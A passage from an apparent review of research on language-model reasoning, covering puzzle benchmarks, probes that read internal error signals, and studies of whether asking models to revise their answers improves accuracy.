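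The output limit doesn't explain failures at eight or ten disks as easily, because the list of moves is much shorter. Random slips could explain some of them, since a model with a 0.1 percent chance of error on each move has only a 36 percent chance of getting all 1,023 moves right for ten disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested the output limit more directly by letting models solve the puzzle in stages, and they still began to fail at around eight disks.

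Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, which shows that they can produce the method without listing every move. But the program appears in many programming textbooks, so a model may recall it, and writing the program is a different skill from carrying out its steps.

He also criticizes the scoring of a river-crossing puzzle in which pairs of people can't cross in certain combinations. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple researchers counted models as wrong for not solving it. This invalidates those results, but not the results for three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that version, although it could write the 31 moves for the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. The Apple researchers suspect that river puzzles with more than two pairs are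 rare online. That would fit the effect of common text on other tasks, but they didn't count how often either puzzle appears.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the voting system that multiplied six-digit numbers also solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The researchers supplied the strategy and gave each move to a separate model call. So the length of a solution isn't a barrier in itself.

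### Questions where reasoning helps less

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short questions with tempting wrong answers. One is whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to have a boat repaired. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best of the eight models, with 80.3 percent of its answers correct. It got 74 percent of the questions right on every run. GPT-4o got 39.7 percent of its answers right.

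Questions in which an object had to be present were among the hardest, and models averaged 40 percent on them. Models did best on questions about rapid growth, averaging 95 percent. Tang suggests that the models may have seen many classic examples, such as lily pads that double every day.

Extended reasoning raised the overall scores of Opus and GPT-5.4 by only about 3 points. GPT-5.4 gained 27 points on questions about social intentions but lost 27 on questions about simple physics. Tang takes the losses as a sign of overthinking, but each category has only five questions, which is too few to support this. The paper says in one place that each question was run ten times, but its total of 300 answers per model implies three runs. The category scores are also consistent with 15 answers per category, not 50, so a loss of 27 points is a difference of four answers.

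BrainBench has no formal human comparison, and some of its answers are debatable. One question asks whether to search online for help or call the provider when the internet connection is down. The expected answer is to call, but someone with mobile data could do either. BrainBench also lacks matching versions of its questions in which the tempting answer is right.

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, He (2026) used 40 published findings about the effects of policies, some of which match what most people would expect and some of which contradict it. In one famous case, daycare centres introduced a fine for parents who picked up their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. He gave each case to four models with five different prompts and repeated each combination ten times.

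In 26 of the cases, the model had to say whether the policy caused an increase, a decrease or no significant change. In this group, asking the model to think step by step raised accuracy over a plain question by 26.7 percentage points on the expected findings and by 13.8 points, from 70.0 to 83.8 percent, on the counterintuitive ones.

He also reports the difference as a change in the odds of a right answer. Over all 40 cases, step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds by 17.3 for expected findings and by about 4.8 for counterintuitive ones. The ratio of the second factor to the first was 0.278, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.56. Both factors are larger than the raw percentages suggest because the statistical model accounts for differences in difficulty between cases.

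Reasoning helped with both kinds of finding, but it helped less when the right answer was surprising. He attributes this to the reasoning starting from the same expectation that causes the error and only partly overcoming it. The errors were also persistent, since taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the counterintuitive cases only from 69 to 72 percent.

But on average across all five prompts, the models did no worse on the counterintuitive cases than on the expected ones, where they scored 68 percent. The three people who checked the labels also agreed only moderately about what counts as surprising. Some of the findings are still disputed, including one of the hardest for the models, that laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime.

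The models also differed greatly. On the counterintuitive cases with three options, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 43.2 percent. GPT-5.2 may have reasoned better or remembered more of the studies. Recalling the famous answer gives a model the wrong answer in the problem with infertile rabbits, but remembering a study here would give it the right one. He found no relation between a study's citation count and how often models got it right, but with 40 cases he could easily have missed one.

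### The same easy questions, sixteen times

Newer models have since replaced most of the models in these studies. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, tests current models on 544 elementary questions. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question, called a seed, and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries but averaged only 85.8 percent on the exam's main measure, family pass⁴. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a family counts only if the model answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

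DeepMind ran each question six times. Family pass⁴ builds on a measure in which a question's score is the share of all possible groups of four runs that contain only right answers. Six runs form 15 groups of four. If one run is wrong, only 5 of those groups are free of errors, so the question's score falls from 100 to 33 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering correctly on 97.8 percent of single tries and getting all 16 answers right in 92.4 percent of families. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, the family score would be about 70 percent (0.978¹⁶). The actual score is much higher, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. Even so, each of the five best models could solve every family at least some of the time.

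These scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts in May or June 2026. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. The five models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, so some questions may be in the exam only because a weaker model failed them.

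At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed question correctly, and according to Faisal, the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. That average isn't comparable with the models' family scores, which require 16 right answers.

The exam isn't a direct measure of pattern-based errors either, because 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31 percent of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23 percent. A familiar pattern can cause a visual error, as when a model reports five fingers on a hand drawn with six, but a model can also miscount mugs because it can't make them out.

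Two of the exam's categories are more like the altered puzzles. One has 13 families of instructions that require a model to suppress its natural output, and the other has 8 families in which it must follow rules for symbols and ignore their usual meanings. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual perception, so the losses Jang and colleagues measured in 2025 may not apply to current models.

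## Signals inside the model that an answer is wrong

Models that always pick their most probable answer sometimes reject an answer they have just given and replace it with the right one. The probabilities that produced the first answer can't explain the correction, because using them again would lead to the same answer. For example, if a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 50 percent and "Paris" 30 percent on a trivia question, it will answer "Lyon", and rechecking those probabilities will still favor "Lyon" even if "Paris" is correct.

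Neuroscientists who study human decisions have two accounts of confidence. In first-order confidence, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. For a language model, that signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. In second-order confidence, a partly separate process evaluates the chosen answer and can signal that it is wrong. For example, someone trying to recall an actor's name may think of one and immediately recognize that it is wrong.

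First-order confidence, the probability a model assigns to an answer, can indicate an error. If a model's most probable answer has a probability of only 20 percent, that answer is probably wrong. But these probabilities can't identify a better answer, because every alternative is rated less probable.

### A judgement stored after the answer

Each position in a text receives information only from earlier positions, so a network predicting the first token of an answer can use only the question. At the token after the answer, it can combine the question with the whole answer and compute how well the two fit.

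In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found signs of such an evaluation in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered trivia questions and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt asked for the rating only after the line break that followed the answer, so the network's activity at the line break couldn't depend on that request.

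The researchers took the activity at the line break after a high-confidence answer and copied it to the same place after a low-confidence one. The model's confidence rating rose, although the question and answer hadn't changed, and the reverse swap lowered it. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had less effect, which suggests that the activity at the line break reflects confidence and not just the content of the answer.

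With a shorter prompt, they also blocked the position that produces the rating from attending directly to the question and answer. This changed about 10 percent of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the line break changed about 21 percent. At least part of the rating therefore comes from an evaluation the network computed before the request.

The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10 percent of the variation in the model's ratings, while the activity at the line break explained 38 percent. But the ratings were not more accurate than the token probabilities. AUROC, a common measure of accuracy here, is the chance that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75, and the model's own rating had an AUROC of 0.71.

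### Checking and changing trivia answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same signal helps the model notice and correct mistakes. They gave Gemma 7,227 trivia questions at a temperature of zero. The model first wrote a short answer and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked whether that answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, they showed it the question, its answer and its verdict, and asked it to answer again.

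It endorsed 98 percent of its right answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. Psychologists combine two such rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Since z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.68) is 0.47, d′ is about 1.6 (the exact rates give 1.67). A model that endorses right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, however high both rates are. Gemma's judgements separated its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but were heavily biased towards endorsement. Most of its rejections were correct, covering about 540 wrong answers and only about 100 right ones.

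Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first answers to 79.2 percent on the second, even though it changed some right answers to wrong ones. It replaced 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of the wrong answers it had endorsed. In both groups, about a third of the replacements were right. Gemma's verdict on a wrong answer therefore predicted whether it would change that answer, but not whether the new answer would be right.

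Kumaran and colleagues argue that the gain must come from the separate evaluation, because at a temperature of zero a second answer can't be better through random sampling. But the first prompt required a short answer without reasoning, while the second answers often contained reasoning, which may account for some of the gain. Researchers could test this by letting the model reason in its answer without evaluating anything first.

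They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's activity, to predict the model's yes-or-no verdict from the activity at the line break. The probe had an AUROC of 0.986 overall and 0.958 among wrong answers alone, where the best combination of token probabilities and stated confidence reached 0.715. The verdict was thus largely predictable before the model was asked to check the answer.

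A probe that predicts the model's verdict on an answer may not detect errors. One probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. When the model was about to endorse a wrong answer, the internal signal usually favoured that answer too.

Gemma rejected wrong answers written by GPT-4o more often than its own. GPT-4o wrote three kinds of wrong answer to 1,929 of the questions, and the prompt attributed every answer to "the candidate". Gemma endorsed 2 percent of the answers from an unrelated field, 11 percent of the clearly wrong answers on the right topic, and 31 percent of the plausible ones. It endorsed 59 percent of its own wrong answers, probably because the associations that led it to an answer also make it more likely to endorse that answer afterwards.

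Knowing which errors the model can repair would be especially useful for self-correction. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, neither its confidence rating nor the strength of its verdict predicted success much better than chance. A probe at the line break reached an AUROC of 0.61, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen successful change above a randomly chosen failed one about 61% of the time. The model's activity at that point therefore contains some information about which changes will succeed, but far too little to decide whether to accept a particular correction.

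Even this modest signal may partly reflect how well the model knows the topic. Kumaran and colleagues estimated this by sampling 20 answers to each question and counting the right ones. After they accounted for this estimate, the probe still improved their predictions of whether the second answer would be right. However, this analysis appears to include all the questions, most of which the model had answered correctly and not changed, so it is weaker evidence about the 856 wrong answers that the model changed.

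The probe predicted successful corrections much better on GPT-4o's wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. But Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly by itself, so the probe may mainly have detected whether Gemma could answer the question.

### Restoring and erasing the signal

To find out whether the model uses the signal, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers. In a sample of 1,000 questions, this cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone, in a layer about halfway up the network, brought d′ back to 0.89. Restoring the activity at the next token did not raise d′, although a probe could read the verdict there too. So a probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answer.

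Erasing the activity at the line break alone had almost no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same signal. At layer 27, erasing the activity at that last token lowered d′ from 1.20 to 0.82, and erasing it at both positions lowered d′ to 0.31. All these experiments measured the effect on the yes-or-no verdict, so they don't show that the signal improves the second answer.

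Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, behaved similarly. It endorsed 95 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 58.5 to 63.2 percent. The AUROC for successful changes was 0.68. When Gemma instead labelled the logical relation between two sentences, the AUROC was 0.86, but Gemma had only two other labels to choose from. The probe for successful changes didn't transfer between this task and trivia, so it probably doesn't detect a general signal that an error is repairable.

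### A check that comes before the calculation

A model can also miss an error in a sum it can do correctly. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) showed four small models solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" and asked whether they were valid. Every model could complete "5 + 8 =" correctly. The models usually detected a wrong sum if the final answer contradicted it, such as 13 apples in this example, but mostly missed the error when the same wrong number appeared in both the sum and the final answer.

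| Model | Wrong sum, right final answer | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90% | 41% |

The table gives the share of cases in which a model both rejected the wrong solution and accepted a correct version of it.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the problem to the order of the layers. Attention heads in the lower and middle layers compare the digits of the sum with those of the final answer, and the model tends to accept the solution if the digits match. The correct sum becomes clearly readable only in later layers. Information passes from lower layers to higher ones, so a middle layer can't use what a later layer has computed, even at an earlier place in the text. The researchers call this separation between computing the sum and checking the answer the validation gap.

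The researchers closed much of this gap by copying activity from a late layer to an early one. If 5 + 8 is wrongly given as 16, the network reads the 1 and then predicts the next digit, which should be 3. The researchers added the late-layer activity at the 1 to an early layer at the next position, where the network reads the 6. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on matching errors by about 81 percentage points, though Llama improved much less.

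A model that writes out "5 + 8 = 13" while checking should avoid the gap without that intervention, because the 13 is then available to every layer. This matters for a model's own solutions, where matching errors are likely to be common because a model usually carries a wrong number forward.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used activity in late layers to guide corrections. They studied Gemma 2 2B on three-digit additions such as 652 + 185. At the equals sign, one probe read the first digit the model was about to write, and another read the first digit of the correct answer. Both were right more than 90 percent of the time, although the model got half the sums in the data wrong. If the two digits differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake.

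The activity for the ten digits was arranged roughly in a circle. A simple probe could therefore read the digit from an angle θ, like the hand of a clock with ten hours:

digit = 10θ / 2π

Separate probes could read the two numbers being added from the network's activity in layer 5, but the correct sum became readable only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the network had computed at least a noisy version of the correct answer, and that the probe had not simply learned to add the two numbers itself.

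For the corrections, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict errors directly. The probe flagged 200 steps in the model's solutions to addition word problems, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. After each flagged step, they added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo only that step. With the best wording, the model kept all 22 right steps, which made the intervention fairly safe, but it corrected only 21 of the 178 wrong ones, or about one in eight.

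### Confident mistakes in mathematics

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for an error signal in longer solutions to mathematics problems. Their probe reads the network's activity h at the last token of a solution and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong:

p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

The activity h is a list of numbers, w gives each number a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The researchers trained the probe on 100 problems. On 200 others, it separated Qwen2.5-3B's right and wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 and its right ones 4.87.

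In one example, the problem was to find how much milk 52 cows produce in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. The model correctly calculated 260 litres a day but multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gave a 93 percent probability of error.

The probe was less accurate for four other models tested on separate problems, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.85. The highest figure in the paper, 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B, comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, which the researchers also used to choose the best layer. That model solved only 33 percent of the problems, while the 7B version solved 62 percent. The researchers limited the length of solutions, and if this cut off many of the larger model's attempts, the probe may have detected unfinished solutions instead of mistakes.

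Yuan and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.79 after only the first step of a solution, which they describe as 98 percent of the performance on the full solution. That percentage comes from a smaller sample, in which the full solution scored 0.80. The first-step score is only 83 percent of the 0.95 in their main result.

A classifier that counted words in the first step had an AUROC of only 0.59. The difference between the two classifiers shows that the network's activity contains more information than word counts do. The researchers conclude that the models conceal errors they detect internally, but the difference doesn't show that the written solution hides this information. Counting words can't reveal that a week doesn't have 30 days, and the error in the cow example is plainly visible in the text.

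### How much of the signal is problem difficulty

A probe can have a high AUROC without detecting a single mistake. Suppose half the problems are easy and models solve them 90 percent of the time, while the other half are hard and models solve them 10 percent of the time. A probe that recognizes only whether a problem is hard would have an AUROC of

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

The first product covers pairs in which the right solution is to an easy problem and the wrong one is to a hard problem. In the other pairs that count, both solutions are to problems of the same difficulty, so the probe does no better than chance.

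To test for this, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions on problems where a model had produced both. They measured the gap in the probe's scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table gives this rough AUROC.

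| Model | AUROC across problems | Problems with both outcomes | d | Approximate AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.96 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.85 | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The 14B model's figure across problems comes from cross-validation on the training problems. The paper's text reports d values from 0.55 to 0.83, but its table lists values from 0.13 to 0.69 for the four ordinary models. In the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 7B, wrong solutions had slightly lower error scores than right ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

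For Qwen2.5-3B, most of the advantage over chance seems to come from differences between problems. A smaller part comes from distinguishing right from wrong solutions to the same problem. These estimates rest on 13 to 24 problems per model, and problems with both right and wrong solutions tend to be of medium difficulty, so the numbers could change considerably with a larger sample.

### Why majority vote chose better solutions

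This also helps explain why the probe was poor at choosing among several solutions. Yuan and colleagues generated up to 12 solutions per problem and picked the one with the lowest error score. Solutions to the same problem share its difficulty, so the part of the score that reflects difficulty can't help choose among them.

| Method with 12 solutions | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one at random | 56% | 72% |
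| Pick the lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
| Take the most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| At least one solution is right | 88% | 91% |

Majority vote takes into account whether the other solutions reach the same answer, information the probe doesn't have. But it would fail when most of the samples make the same tempting mistake. A good internal signal would be most valuable in those cases, and the averages don't show how well the probe did on them. The researchers also didn't try weighting each vote by confidence.

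Across different problems, the same probe detected Qwen2.5-3B's errors with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five sampled solutions. So the probe might still help decide which problems need a stronger model or a human check.

### Other attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried three other ways to use the signal. One was to alter the network's activity while it wrote a solution:

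h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

Here ŵ is the direction in which the probe's error score rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the change. The best result was a gain of 4 percentage points for the 7B model at α = 8, the strongest setting. The 3B model lost 6 points at that setting.

This is a poor test of steering towards correct reasoning because the formula multiplies the activity along the error direction by 1 − α. At α = 1 it only removes the signal. At α = 8 it reverses the signal and makes it seven times as large, so activity that pointed away from error would point strongly towards it.

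When the researchers also asked the models to review every solution they had written, accuracy fell by 3 points in both models. Accuracy rose by 1 point when the researchers requested revisions only for solutions they knew were wrong. Even with a perfect error detector, then, asking for revisions would have improved accuracy very little, because the models could rarely fix their errors.

Finally, they copied activity from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. This lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65 to 35 percent, and an equal blend of the copied and original activity lowered it to zero. But the copied activity came from a different text, so it may have disrupted the network regardless of what it contained about errors. In a related test, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent, although the paper describes all its interventions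 as failures. These percentages are consistent with only 15 attempts, in which case the gain was two correct answers.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A more precise signal would show where a solution failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this with two Qwen3 reasoning models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. They cut each wrong solution off at many points and let the model continue from there several times, usually eight. The share of right answers estimates V_t, the chance of still succeeding after step t. They then took the highest chance at that step or any later one:

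V*_t = max V_s over all s ≥ t

If V*_t is 0.1 or less at the start, the problem is probably beyond the model. If it stays above 0.1 to the end, the solution is a near miss, and another attempt could well succeed. If it drops to 0.1 or below partway through, one step has ruined a solution that could still have succeeded.

A probe the researchers trained on final answers separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The gap between the probe and the text classifier is much smaller than the one Yuan and colleagues found with word counts, though the models and problems also differ.

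For the larger model, the probe rated 81 percent of the derailed solutions as probably right, but only 47 percent of the near misses. The warning was therefore weaker for errors the model could no longer escape. A differently designed probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations, reversed the order, so this pattern isn't a fixed property of the network.

Probes were also poor at finding the step where a solution went wrong. This step typically came 70 to 75 percent of the way through, so the researchers compared the probes with a rule that picks a late step using only the solution's length. In the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes beat it in one of two versions, so the model's activity may contain a little information about the step's location.

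The labels are noisy too. A continuation with a 20 percent chance of success fails eight times in a row about 17 percent of the time, so some steps labeled as fatal may still have left a chance of reaching the right answer. For about half of the solutions, the researchers also took the activity for the final step from a point in an earlier step. A better probe might therefore still find the failing step.

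### Why some interventions worked

The interventions on trivia and sums supplied specific information. Kumaran and colleagues restored activity that the network had computed for the same question and answer, and Bertolazzi and colleagues gave the check a number it was missing. The interventions on mathematics used either a general direction associated with errors or activity from another solution, neither of which contains the missing step of an argument.

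The measures of success also differed. Restoring the activity at the line break helped Gemma judge an answer, while Yuan and colleagues measured whether a model solved more problems. The signal can therefore affect a verdict on a trivia answer without being able to improve a mathematical solution. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal" fits their own results better than it fits the trivia experiments.

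Longer reasoning also makes the signal harder to control. In the earlier confidence study by Kumaran and colleagues, restoring activity at the line break still worked in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Erasing that activity had little effect, because many places in the chain of thought carried information about confidence.

All of these experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger models. None of the experiments trained a model to act on its own error signal, though Yuan and colleagues suggest such training may be necessary.

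## Asking a model to revise its answer

Anyone can ask a language model to check its work, even though most users can't read its internal activity. In the usual procedure, the model answers a question, reviews its answer and writes down any problems, and then answers again with the question, the first answer and the review in its prompt. Developers can repeat the review and revision, and some skip the written review. Researchers call the procedure intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside information about whether its first answer was wrong.

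### Rescues and regressions

A revision can rescue a wrong answer, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, which is a regression. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right at first, f the share of its wrong answers that revision rescues, and b the share of its right answers that revision loses. Accuracy after the revision is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f, so the change is

Δ = (1 − a)f − ab

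Suppose revision corrects a fraction f = 0.20 of a model's wrong answers and makes a fraction b = 0.03 of its right answers wrong. A model that starts at 60 percent accuracy gains 0.40 × 0.20 − 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points. A model that starts at 90 percent has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones that revision can change, so its accuracy changes by 0.10 × 0.20 − 0.90 × 0.03 = −0.007, a loss of 0.7 points. The gains and losses cancel when the starting accuracy is f/(f + b), which is 87 percent here.

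In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured how often revision corrected wrong answers and how often it made right answers wrong in 29 open models. Llama 3.1 70B answered 89.3 percent of the questions correctly on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When it revised, it corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35 percent) and changed 159 of its 2,921 right answers to wrong ones (5.4 percent). Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on the school word problems of GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

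Some of the gains on GSM8K may overstate how much revision helps. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 17.4 to 43.0 percent, but the older Llama 3 8B solved 74 percent of such problems in Apple's GSM-Symbolic study. Something in the set-up probably made the first answers less accurate, and revision made up part of the loss.

### Gains that depended on the answer key

Early studies of revision reported large improvements in reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The model revised only if its answer was wrong, so it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. This sets b to 0 in the formula, so the change can't be negative.

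The researchers ran the procedure with and without the answer key, for up to two rounds of revision. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
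| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. Even the gains with the key overstate how much the models corrected. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guesses a new option each round and stops when it is right would fix half of its errors in two rounds by chance, compared with the 57 percent that GPT-3.5 fixed.

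Huang and colleagues found another problem in a study of Self-Refine, a method that had improved a model's results when it had to write text using a list of given concepts. The revision prompt contained instructions that were missing from the first prompt. When the researchers added these instructions to the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 percent, and revision lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

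### Neutral prompts

A year later, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) that the prompts were biased. Telling a model to "find problems" with its answer implies that there are some. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass is most likely in a field. When asked to find problems, it responds that snakes also live elsewhere and changes its answer to a tropical forest. Their neutral prompt asks the model to verify whether its response is the most appropriate one, without using the words "correct" or "incorrect". They also set the temperature to zero, because random sampling can change the model's judgment of its own answer.

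The table gives accuracy over all questions in the tests they used, six for most models.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

The wording matters, since the biased prompt lowered scores by 6 to 12 points for three of the models. But the neutral prompt raised them by only about 1 point at most. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 got just one more question right out of 1,221.

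Some of the gain may also come from extra reasoning. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA directly and gave its reasons only during the review, its score rose from 75.35 to 75.92 percent, the same score it got when it simply reasoned in its first answer.

Temperature probably matters less than wording. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at a temperature of zero, and both still lost accuracy. With their mildest prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by only one word problem in 200, while Llama 2 fell from 62 to 41 percent after two rounds. Zhang compared five prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, and the neutral prompt lowered average accuracy the least.

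Liu and colleagues report much larger gains for one newer model, Qwen 2.5 14B, whose accuracy on three tests rose from 73.7 to 85.4 percent. They suggest that larger models may be better at self-correction. But the 14B model's first answers were less accurate than the 3B version's, which scored 80.6 percent, so here too revision may have made up for unusually poor first answers.

### What newer models do

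In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models at a temperature of zero. The results depended heavily on how easily a model can check an answer. In a satisfiability problem (SAT), the model must make each variable true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding a suitable combination can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the table uses its multiple-choice questions. The values of f and b are calculated from the paper's counts.

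| Model | Test | a | f | b | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 76% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | SAT | 79% | 68% | 0.5% | +14.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97% | 100% | 0% | +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH | 35% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | BBEH | 39% | 11% | 8% | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH | 84% | 25% | 3.5% | +1.1 |

On SAT, the models corrected most of their errors and kept almost all of their right answers. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more than a third of its right answers, and Gemini 3 Pro's small gain was not statistically significant.

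The regressions were worst on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11 percent right at first and then changed 77 percent of those to wrong answers. Many of the right answers must have been lucky guesses, so a review would have no basis for keeping them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 34 percent right at first and changed 27 percent of those to wrong answers, but it corrected enough wrong answers to gain 1.2 points overall.

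*MatSciBench* (2025) examined why regressions happen, using materials science problems. When five models without extended reasoning revised their answers, 233 answers improved and 342 got worse. In about 70 percent of the regressions, the review had reported a problem that didn't exist. Checking such a solution often takes nearly as much knowledge as solving the problem, so a model that lacks the knowledge will also write poor reviews.

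One remedy is to revise only the answers that are probably wrong, so that fewer correct answers are at risk of being changed. Zhang trained classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, selective revision left accuracy at 56.1 percent, when revising everything would have raised it to 83.7. These results are exploratory, because Zhang couldn't confirm in every case that the questions used for training and testing were separate.

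### Repairing an error that someone else has found

If false criticism is the main problem, a model should do better when it knows where the error is. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, using solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, such as sorting words or tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in most of the solutions, and a program marked the rest. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding these steps, and it was right 52.9 percent of the time.

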